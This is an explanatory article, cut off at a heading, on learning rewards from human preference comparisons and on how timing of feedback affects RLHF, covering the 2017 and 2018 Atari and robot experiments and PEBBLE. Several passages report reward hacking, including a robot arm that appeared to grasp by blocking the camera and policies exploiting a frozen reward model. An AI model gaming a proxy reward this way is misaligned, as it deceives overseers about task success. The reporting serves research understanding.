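# Learning rewards from human preferences, and how fast human feedback can correct a learning system

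## How a reward function is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person compares two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. A program uses many such answers to fit a reward function, a formula that gives any behaviour a score, and a learning algorithm then trains the machine to score highly. Researchers developed the method on video games and simulated robots in the 2010s, and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Developers of language models still use it, now as one of several training stages.

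The system keeps changing while people compare its behaviour, so a comparison corrects it only if it arrives soon enough and concerns behaviour that still matters. How serious this timing problem is depends on how the system's parts work together.

### Policies and rewards

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random. The algorithm shifts the policy towards the choices that brought more reward, and after many trials the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when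 it is warm.

Someone has to write the reward function, but for most tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for most later work, gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A formula over the robot's sensor readings will capture only part of what the owner wants, but training will still push the formula's value up. The result is usually called reward hacking, where the policy scores well through behaviour that its designers did not want.

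Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They treat the written reward as a proxy for the true reward, which is the score the designers have in mind. Researchers know the true reward only in test environments, such as games that display points. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They proved that, across the set of all randomised policies, no imperfect proxy meets this very demanding condition unless one of the two rewards is constant, in which case that reward gives a system nothing to learn from.

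A person could replace the formula and reward each action by hand. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this takes a great deal of effort, that the learner has to wait for every reward, and that people find it hard to give consistent numbers. The number of actions alone usually rules it out. A single run on an Atari video game in the work of Christiano and colleagues lasted 50 million time steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second.

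They got round this by having people judge a small sample and training a reward model on the answers. A reward model is a neural network that predicts how good a judge would find a behaviour, so it can score the other 900 hours without human judges. The judge may be a paid labeller, a user or one of the researchers. Many experiments use a simulated judge, which is a program that answers according to a reward the experimenters already know.

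### Comparing instead of scoring

Most of the field asks judges to compare items rather than score them, and there is decent evidence that people are better at comparing. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people per task. Some people gave each item a number, and others chose between two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. When people judged distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for comparing and 46% for scoring, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. The difference in errors was small for rating advertising taglines, the most subjective task, where error was measured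 as disagreement between people (29% for comparing and 31% for scoring). These results suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting.

One problem with scores is that annotators use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their marks at the very top or bottom ranged from 10% to 81%. The study found moderately closer agreement among annotators who compared pairs.

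Comparisons may also be easier because people take shortcuts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers assess legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring one document against detailed criteria took 4.73. Comparisons favoured the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and scores did so 54.2% of the time. But the documents intended to be better were also longer. After reversing the lengths and repeating the comparisons, the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference was associated with length. Length may be part of quality in legal work, but it may equally be a shortcut that hurried readers use, and a reward model fitted to their answers would learn to use it too.

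A comparison between two clips provides only one bit of information, so 5,500 of them, a large set by the standards of the 2017 work, hold less than 700 bytes. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a reward model trained on so little information can easily attribute reward to the wrong feature of a behaviour.

### The loop, step by step

The algorithm of Christiano and colleagues has four steps, and most later versions keep them.

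1. The policy acts in its environment, and the program records what happens.
2. The program cuts segments from the recordings, clips of one or two seconds, and shows a judge two of them. The instruction to contractors was to "select the one in which better things happen". They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The program stores the answer and refits the reward model to all the answers it holds. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and a "can't tell" drops out.
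4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores, as if the environment had supplied them. The changed policy goes on acting, and its new behaviour becomes material for new pairs.

These steps run at the same time, so the policy keeps training on the current reward model while the judge is still reviewing clips. This makes the method practical, but it also means the policy can change faster than the judge can correct it.

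The arrangement is a feedback loop because a judge can only compare things the policy has done. Early on, a simulated robot flails, so the judge's answers concern better and worse ways of flailing and teach the reward model almost nothing about running. Once the policy has improved enough to reach new situations, the reward model's scores there are guesses until someone compares clips from those situations. The new answers change the scores, the scores change the policy, and the policy moves on to situations that nobody has judged yet. When Christiano and colleagues took all their comparisons from the start of training on the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same volley went on indefinitely.

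Two design choices therefore matter a good deal. One is which pairs to show the judge. Active query selection means choosing the pairs whose answers should improve the reward model most. To do this, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models at once, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent the judge the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

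The other choice is when to ask for comparisons. The schedule put many questions early and fewer later. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from the untrained policy. In the Atari games, the rate of questions fell as training went on, and by 50 million frames it should have been about an eleventh of its starting value. Asking early makes sense because an early error in the reward model can misdirect the whole run. But this schedule also means that the most capable version of the policy gets the least scrutiny per hour of play. As a partial remedy, the Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that old answers could not outweigh new ones.

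Feedback is offline if judges give all their comparisons before the policy starts training, batched if they give them in rounds between training runs, and online if they continue during training. Commercial work with language models tends to use batches. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling company as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, with the hope of visible improvement by week four or five.

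### From answers to numbers

A judge says "the left clip", and the reward model has to produce a number. The link is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one behaviour grows with the difference between the two rewards, along an S-shaped logistic curve. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's scores over every time step of clip A, and R(B) likewise. Then:

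P(judge prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, clips with total rewards of 102 and 101 get the same prediction as clips with total rewards of 2 and 1. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and programs usually rescale the scores before training on them.

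To fit the reward model, the program adjusts it until the judge's actual answers look as probable as possible. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored comparisons:

loss = −Σ [ m(A) · ln P(judge prefers A) + m(B) · ln P(judge prefers B) ]

Here m(A) is 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B, and both m(A) and m(B) are one half for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The predicted chance that the judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.731. If the judge prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the judge prefers B, it is −ln 0.269 = 1.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to each total is also about 2.7 times as large when the judge prefers B, so a few disagreements can reverse the reward model's predictions.

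People misclick and lose concentration, even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random. The chance for A then becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. On a close pair the correction hardly matters. On a lopsided one it matters a lot:

| Totals for A and B | Assumption about the judge | Chance of preferring A | Loss if the judge picks A | Loss if the judge picks B |
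|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | plain Bradley–Terry | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 and 1 | one answer in ten random | 0.708 | 0.345 | 1.231 |
| 11 and 1 | plain Bradley–Terry | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.000 |
| 11 and 1 | one answer in ten random | 0.950 | 0.051 | 2.995 |

Under the plain model, one mistaken answer on an obvious pair adds as much to the loss as 32 ordinary agreements on a close pair. With the allowance for random answers, no mistake can add more than about 3.

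The S-curve seems to be a roughly fair picture of how people choose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Larger differences therefore led to more consistent judgements, as the model assumes. The sample is small, but participants failed to repeat a strong preference in about a quarter of cases, which suggests that it is sensible to include an error rate that never falls to zero.

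The judge's answer applies to a whole clip, which in the robot tasks covered between 15 and 60 time steps, but the policy needs a reward at each step. The reward model has to estimate from many overlapping answers how much each step contributed.

### The version for language models

For a chatbot, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole written response. A judge compares two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model r(x, y) gives a single score to response y on prompt x. The model is fitted as before, and the loss for one comparison is −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number.

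The large difference is the starting point. A robot policy begins with random movements, whereas a language model already writes fluent text that the training could ruin. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore trained the policy on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy produces response y to prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the response's reward falls by about 0.3 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. Most implementations still used this penalty in 2026,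 according to Lambert. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. One is that it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid, which affects how quickly new feedback is needed. Comparisons of the starting model's responses are most informative about similar responses. To keep feedback relevant, judges can supply new comparisons faster, or developers can limit how far the policy moves so that the old comparisons stay useful for longer. Limiting the policy also gives up any improvement that would have required moving further.

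If the policy moves too far, training leads to over-optimisation, where the true reward starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but the reward model is a slightly inaccurate measure of the true reward. Over-optimisation often produces behaviour called reward hacking, such as long, confident answers that help nobody.

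### Four measures of pace

Studies of this method report the human effort it requires in different units, and a result that looks good in one unit can be poor in another.

Papers most often report the number of comparisons, but comparisons vary in how much information they carry. Ziegler and colleagues asked judges to pick the best of four responses, to get more information for the time they spent reading the prompt. Such a choice can carry twice the information of a choice between two.

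The human time required is the number of comparisons multiplied by the time each one takes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare a pair of clips, so they could make 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. The lawyers Yang and colleagues recruited worked at a pace of about 31 an hour.

The share of behaviour judged is the fraction of the policy's behaviour in training that a judge saw. In an Atari run with 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 time steps, judges saw at most 275,000 of 50 million steps, or about half of one per cent. The reward model scored the rest without a judge checking it. The method is designed to keep this share low, which is harmless as long as the unseen behaviour resembles what the judges saw.

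Loop time is the time from when a behaviour appears to when a system changed by feedback on that behaviour is running. The few seconds a judge takes to answer are usually a small part of it. The clip also has to reach the judge, the answer has to reach the reward model, the reward model has to be refitted, and the policy has to train on the new scores until it behaves differently. Hiring more judges increases the number of comparisons but may not shorten the loop time.

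Whether a feedback loop of hours or days is fast enough depends on how quickly the system learns. An Atari run took about a day, so answers delivered weekly would have arrived after it ended. Ziegler and colleagues, who trained language models, paused training whenever the answers fell behind schedule. They still refitted the reward model only 19 times after the first fit, at equal steps in the number of answers, and their schedule called for three quarters of the answers collected after that first fit to arrive by the halfway point of training. If the steps divided those answers into twenty equal batches, the reward model stayed fixed for roughly the last 22% of the policy's training.

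## Experiments with people judging games and simulated robots

People trained programs by reacting to their behaviour for years before Christiano and colleagues did it with large neural networks. The early feedback loops were very fast but required a person's constant attention.

### Feedback on every action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system in which a person watches a program act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. After each press, the program updates its estimate of what the person approves of, and at the next step it takes the action with the highest estimated approval. The time between an action and the resulting update is about as long as a human reaction.

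Nine people trained programs to play Tetris by giving them feedback, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines per game. The other learning algorithms in the comparison cleared five lines or none at that stage, but the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further.

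Tetris suited the method because the program acted less than once a second. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds. In Knox and Stone's experience, people can label individual actions when several seconds pass between them, but not when several actions happen each second. The program therefore spread the credit from each of the person's key presses over the actions it had taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

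An Atari run of 50 million steps is far outside this range. At one key press per second, a person would need almost 14,000 hours to respond to every step, or about seven years of full-time work. TAMER could keep using its estimate after the trainer left, but it chose each action for the immediate approval it was likely to get, so the trainer had to account for all long-term consequences.

Approval can also become outdated. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a later method, COACH, which assumes that people judge an action relative to what the policy usually does. If so, people praise the same action less as the policy improves, and an early "good" may mislead a program that is still learning from it much later. Comparisons probably have less of this problem, because the judge applies the same standard to both clips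 at the time.

Several groups had tried learning from comparisons on small problems. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, asked whether each new run was better than the best so far. After about 15 runs on each of two simple tasks, their program caught up with a rival method that started from an expert's demonstration. Schoenauer, Akrour and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, reported that a handful of interactions was enough for some benchmark problems.

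In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli replaced complete runs with pairs of short clips that began from the same situation, and let the program choose its questions. On Mountain Car, the program did as well with 50 comparisons it chose as with more than 500 random ones, but choosing helped very little on two of the other three tasks. A simulated judge answered the questions in this study and in *APRIL*, so both measured how much a program can learn from correct answers and didn't test whether people could give them.

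### Eight robot tasks and seven Atari games

The 2017 experiments adopted Wilson and colleagues' use of short clips but did not require the two clips being compared to start from the same situation. They used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, but less than ten times as much human time, because the clips were short.

Christiano and colleagues tried to make the judges the only source of information about the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended, since a program whose episodes end whenever it dies can infer that dying matters. In the robot tasks, they removed a penalty for using large forces, which a person watching a video couldn't see.

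Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the answers. They received a short guide for each task and, for Atari games, were told to play for five minutes first. They spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task.

The robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Five robots had to move to the right, an arm had to reach a target, and two tasks involved balancing pendulums. With 700 comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although their progress was less steady. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model assigns reward to behavior that usually comes before a reward, so the policy is rewarded earlier than it would be under the original formula.

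Human answers were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, depending on the task, but on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, they were clearly better. The researchers had told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to help it learn to move. The original reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. So the gain on Ant came at least partly from the researchers' instruction, which a simulated judge following the original reward did not have.

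The Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons for each of the seven games. With simulated judges, the policy came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 comparisons. It also came close on Seaquest and Qbert, but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it improved a lot but never reached that level.

On most games, agents trained with human judges did about as well as agents trained with simulated judges, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained with 40% fewer comparisons from a simulated judge. The researchers offer three possible reasons for the gap: mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and the irregular times at which contractors worked, which can produce many answers about one stage of the policy's development and few about the next. Nobody measured how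 much of the gap came from this uneven timing.

Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its tiles, was the clear failure. With human judges, the policy never learned to finish the first level. The researchers thought that clips of one or two seconds might be too confusing to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's own account of the work, that on "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all".

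In the racing game Enduro, however, the policy trained on the contractors' preferences beat the same learning algorithm with access to the true reward. Points in Enduro come from overtaking, and a program that steers at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. A simulated judge that follows the points has the same problem. The contractors tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing a car.

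### Behaviours without a score

Games with known scores are useful for testing, but the method is meant for tasks that have none. The researchers therefore taught three behaviours for which nobody had a reward function, this time answering the questions themselves:

- Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do backflips repeatedly and land upright, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.
- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg, from 800 comparisons in less than an hour.
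- The car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars, from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the backflip learned from human feedback with one trained on a hand-written reward function. The researchers spent two hours writing that function. It worked, but they found the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one learned from feedback. Learning from feedback took under an hour of the judge's attention, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

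The backflip is good evidence that a person can specify a movement just by recognising it. It's weaker evidence that contractors or users could do the same, because the judges had designed the system and presumably knew which answers would help. There was no score to check, so the evidence of success is the video.

In the same post, OpenAI described a failure that faster feedback would not have prevented. A robot meant to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges approved of what they saw, so more comparisons from the same camera angle would presumably have reinforced this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

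### Choosing the clips and the moment

Each of the three reward models was trained on its own random resample of the stored answers. The models tend to agree where many answers support the same preference and to differ where there are few answers. The policy was trained on the average of their rescaled scores.

The program used the differences between the three models to choose its questions, favoring pairs of clips for which their predictions varied widely. If all three models put the chance that a judge prefers the left clip at 0.9, the variance is zero, so there is little reason to ask about that pair. The variance is also zero if all three predict 0.5, meaning that they rate the clips about equally good. If they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.11, and an answer will show that at least one model is wrong. Ideally the program would have estimated how much each answer would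 improve the final policy, but the researchers left that for later work.

Comparisons also became less frequent as training went on. On Atari their rate was roughly proportional to 5 million / (T + 5 million), where T is the number of steps so far. If 5,000 of the 5,500 comparisons followed this rule and a run took a day, an answer was needed every 4 or 5 seconds at the start and every 45 to 50 seconds at the end. One contractor answering in 3 to 5 seconds could just about have kept up at first and would have been idle most of the time later.

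Under the same rule, the share of behaviour that people judged fell during training. It averaged 0.5%, but according to the schedule, judges saw roughly 1.5% of the first 5 million steps and about 0.2% of the last 5 million. Near the end, the policy played for about half an hour of game time between one question and the next.

The program used answers quickly once they arrived. The reward model typically processed one stored answer for every ten steps of play, so it went through its latest 3,000 answers about once a minute. The arrival of answers was less predictable. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and their guide warned that the server sometimes ran out of clips and told them to wait a minute and refresh the page when it did. Progress on the Hopper task was irregular because one contractor didn't keep to the schedule.

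### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. They used simulated judges and averaged the results over five runs on each robot task and three on each Atari game.

The most important result for the pace of feedback came from a test that collected all the comparisons at the beginning. The policy did badly, sometimes in strange ways. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely scores, so early clips probably show many lost points and few won. A reward model can learn from these clips that losing a point is bad, but it has little basis for rating a long rally, which the untrained player never produces, or for preferring a winning shot to another safe return.

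Leike and colleagues explain that when the reward model guesses too high for such unjudged situations, training pushes the policy towards them.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally have to keep giving feedback while the policy learns, rather than give it all in advance. Their test supports this for reward models that start with no knowledge of the task and are trained only on clumsy behaviour. But it compared only feedback throughout training with feedback at the start, so it doesn't show how often new answers are needed. It also doesn't show that a fixed set of comparisons must fail if it includes skilled play. The test is widely cited as a reason to keep people involved during training, but its feedback came from a program that answered instantly and without mistakes.

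Other tests compared two kinds of feedback, comparisons between clips and exact numerical scores for each clip. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, even though a score contains more information. The size of the rewards varied a lot, which made the scores hard to predict. On Atari, the researchers reduced rewards to little more than their sign, and neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

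The program would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same performance if judges had compared single frames instead of clips. Longer clips improved the reward model more per answer but less per frame. Judges needed a moment to understand even a short clip, and beyond that point their judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose clips of one to two seconds, the shortest for which this proportional growth had begun.

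Choosing questions by disagreement gave mixed results, which is a little disappointing after the tenfold saving that Wilson and colleagues found on Mountain Car. But they used policies with between 12 and 100 adjustable numbers, and could compute fairly directly how much an answer would change the program's probability estimates.

### What the judging cost

Published figures for the share of behaviour judged differ. The longer version of the 2017 paper gives less than 1%, which fits the 0.5% for Atari. The conference abstract by Christiano and colleagues and DeepMind's account both give about 0.1%. At that share, judges would have compared only about 1,000 pairs of clips in an Atari run, not 5,500. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes out of 70 hours, or about 1%. The 0.1% figure seems to be wrong for the main experiments, though all of these shares are small.

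In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25, since it took about a day on a machine rented for $700 a month. Five thousand human comparisons took about five hours, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that further reductions in the number of comparisons would bring diminishing returns because the two costs were already similar.

This is reasonable on their own figures, since halving the comparisons would have saved $18 out of $61. (Later work on simulated robots, such as the PEBBLE algorithm, did reduce the number of comparisons.) But the argument depends on judgements that anyone can make in under four seconds. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues made about 31 comparisons an hour. At that pace, 5,000 comparisons would take a single judge 161 hours, or four working weeks, while the training run would still take a day. The comparisons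 would cost nearly $1,200 even at the minimum wage.

Leike and colleagues gave a less favorable assessment of the numbers than the paper did, writing that several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips was still too many for real-world problems.

### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed two weaknesses of the earlier method. A policy that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing, and a person giving comparisons supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour. They therefore trained the policy to imitate an expert before the comparisons began, using three to nine episodes of each of nine games recorded by an experienced game tester.

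With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points, comparisons alone made no progress. In Enduro, the demonstrations made the results worse because the expert wasn't very good at the game.

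Comparisons still lost a lot of information. With demonstrations and simulated comparisons, the policy scored about 35,000 on Hero, while the same algorithm with the true reward scored 106,000. On Seaquest the scores were 500 and 12,400. A comparison has the same result whether one clip earned 11 points and the other 10, or one earned 100 and the other 10. The reward model can learn the size of the difference only if its data includes other pairs that connect the two clips. In Seaquest the policy never learned to bring the submarine up for air, partly because the comparisons didn't show how much more it would earn by rescuing divers than by shooting.

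The team also replaced the learning algorithm. The 2017 Atari work had adjusted the policy directly, while Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, which estimates the long-run value of each possible action. Their comparison of the two, without demonstrations, gives these approximate scores:

| Game | 2017 algorithm, 5,500 comparisons | DQN, 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
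| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The difference in the number of comparisons is too small to explain much of this. On Enduro, DQN learned to play well from a simulated judge that gave no special encouragement for nearly overtaking. The human judges in the 2017 experiment therefore seem to have had an advantage because they made up for the algorithm's poor exploration, and they would probably help less if the learner could find good strategies by itself.

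Ibarz and colleagues also dropped the three-model ensemble, because choosing questions by disagreement among the models worked no better than random choice in their tests and slowed the reward model's updates.

### When the reward model stops changing

Their experiment on reward hacking is probably the most informative part of the study for the question of pace. They took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy was not significantly better than the original on any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start, and it was much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's scores rose while the game score collapsed.

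The frozen model had learned from the behaviour of one policy, and the new policy found different behaviour that the model scored too highly. The learned reward was fairly accurate when added up over 1,000 steps but less so over 25, and in some games a policy could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. With continuing feedback, judges could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common. During normal training, the researchers saw the game score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the answers contained many errors. They found persistent reward hacking only when feedback had stopped.

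This is stronger evidence than the Pong result, because the frozen models had already trained one successful policy and had learned from much more than unskilled play. It suggests that, at least in some games, a reward model remains reliable only for the policy it was trained alongside. Again, though, the best runs came from simulated judges, which answered immediately after every 100,000 steps, before the policy trained any further.

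### When the judges try to help

The human judges in this study were contractors who labelled clips about every six hours. In that time, the policy took about 1.2 million steps, equal to 22 hours of play. A full run would have taken around ten days, with roughly 40 rounds of labelling.

Training on human feedback gave better results than training on simulated feedback only on BeamRider. Results were similar on most games but clearly worse with human feedback on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The researchers attributed much of the shortfall to judges trying to encourage useful habits. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an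 easy hit when play restarted.

Judges also favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This produced what the researchers call "reward pits", where the policy repeated the approved movement and got no further. Similar encouragement had helped on Ant and Enduro in 2017. The difference may be whether the encouraged behaviour normally leads to the real goal, which is hard for a judge to tell from clips of 1.7 seconds.

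Simple mistakes, which made up between 5% and 10% of the human answers, also contributed. When the researchers added errors at this rate to simulated answers, performance hardly dropped in most games but was poor in Montezuma's Revenge.

Dropping the ball in Pong is a different problem from the hacking of a frozen reward model. With the frozen model, the policy exploited scores that no judge had endorsed, so new answers could correct them, and faster feedback helps. In Pong, the reward model had learned what the judges' answers implied, and another round of answers based on the same priorities would have confirmed it. To fix this, someone has to notice that the answers themselves are teaching the policy the wrong behavior. The researchers could notice because they had the game's score for comparison.

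### What a single run can establish

Both studies trained one policy per task or setting with human judges, but averaged several runs with simulated judges. The comparison between human and simulated judges is therefore much less certain than it looks from the curves.

Chance has a large effect on this kind of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of TRPO, the algorithm from the 2017 robot experiments, on the simulated cheetah. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016) even though the method was the same. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) repeats the warning and notes that using five seeds or fewer was common. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge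 of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), most researchers still ran only 3 to 10, because more runs often required too much computing.

If two averages of five runs can differ that much by luck, we can't tell from a single run with human judges whether people are half as efficient as a simulated judge or equally efficient. The Qbert failure is also hard to interpret, because human and simulated judges did about equally well on Qbert in the 2018 study. The policies in that study started from demonstrations and were trained with a different algorithm, so the later result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it makes it risky to conclude that people cannot judge Qbert from short clips.

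These experiments showed that non-experts can guide a policy through a day of training on a task they understand at a glance, while looking at less than 1% of its behaviour. A single run is enough to show that this is possible, because a policy would not learn by luck to do repeated backflips with upright landings, or to race well without access to the score.

These experiments did not establish how much delay such training can tolerate. In the 2018 study, human answers came every six hours and simulated answers came immediately, so the human runs differed from the simulated ones in both judgement and timing. The researchers attributed the gap to judgement, with good evidence from the answers, but some of it could have come from the delay. Separating the two effects would take several runs at each of two or more delays, with the same judges and the same number of comparisons. Neither team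 tried this, though ten runs at each of two delays would have cost about $1,200 per game at 2017 prices.

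## Experiments with simulated judges in robot tasks

Comparing learning methods reliably takes many runs, which together need more answers than people can give. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on six robot tasks at five rates of judging error, with ten runs of each combination. These 1,500 runs used about 19 million comparisons. At the 3 to 5 seconds per comparison that contractors needed in 2017, one person working full time would have needed 8 to 13 years to answer them all.

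The judge was therefore a program, as in most studies of this kind. The simplest simulated judge adds up the true reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. It answers immediately and costs almost nothing to run. Because the experimenters know the true reward, they can measure exactly how good the finished policy is, whereas they have only the video to judge a backflip taught by a person.

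Experiments with simulated judges measure how many answers a learning program needs when the answers follow a known rule. They can't show whether people's answers follow a similar rule, and the few studies that checked found large differences.

### Exploring before the first question

Many later methods for simulated robots build on PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), an algorithm designed to need fewer comparisons than the 2017 method. PEBBLE differs from that method in three ways.

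The first change concerns the start of training. An untrained robot only twitches, so its clips give a judge little to choose between. PEBBLE lets the robot explore for 10,000 steps before it asks anything, and during this time the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s is the robot's current state, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, and s_k is the k-th nearest stored state. The reward is low when the robot keeps doing the same thing, because the nearest stored states are close, and it rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, each time the distance to s_k doubles. This teaches the robot to move in many different ways, so the judge's first answers can be about more useful behaviour than twitching.

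The second change is to reuse old experience. The 2017 robot experiments used an algorithm that learns from the policy's latest behaviour and then discards it. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, which stores every step and learns from it repeatedly, so the robot needs much less practice. But each stored step keeps the score that the reward model gave it at the time, so after a few rounds of questions the store would hold scores from several versions of the reward model, including some that later answers had contradicted.

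PEBBLE therefore recalculates the score of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. This third change, relabelling, probably shortens the loop time too, because once a new answer has updated the reward model, the policy can learn from the correction without the robot first repeating the behaviour.

After the exploration phase, the program alternates between asking questions and training. It favors pairs for which the reward model predicts a chance close to 50% that the judge will prefer either option. Under the 2017 rule, the program would skip such a pair if all three reward models agreed on 50%, but PEBBLE's rule ranks it highest because the answer is hardest to predict.

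### How few comparisons are enough

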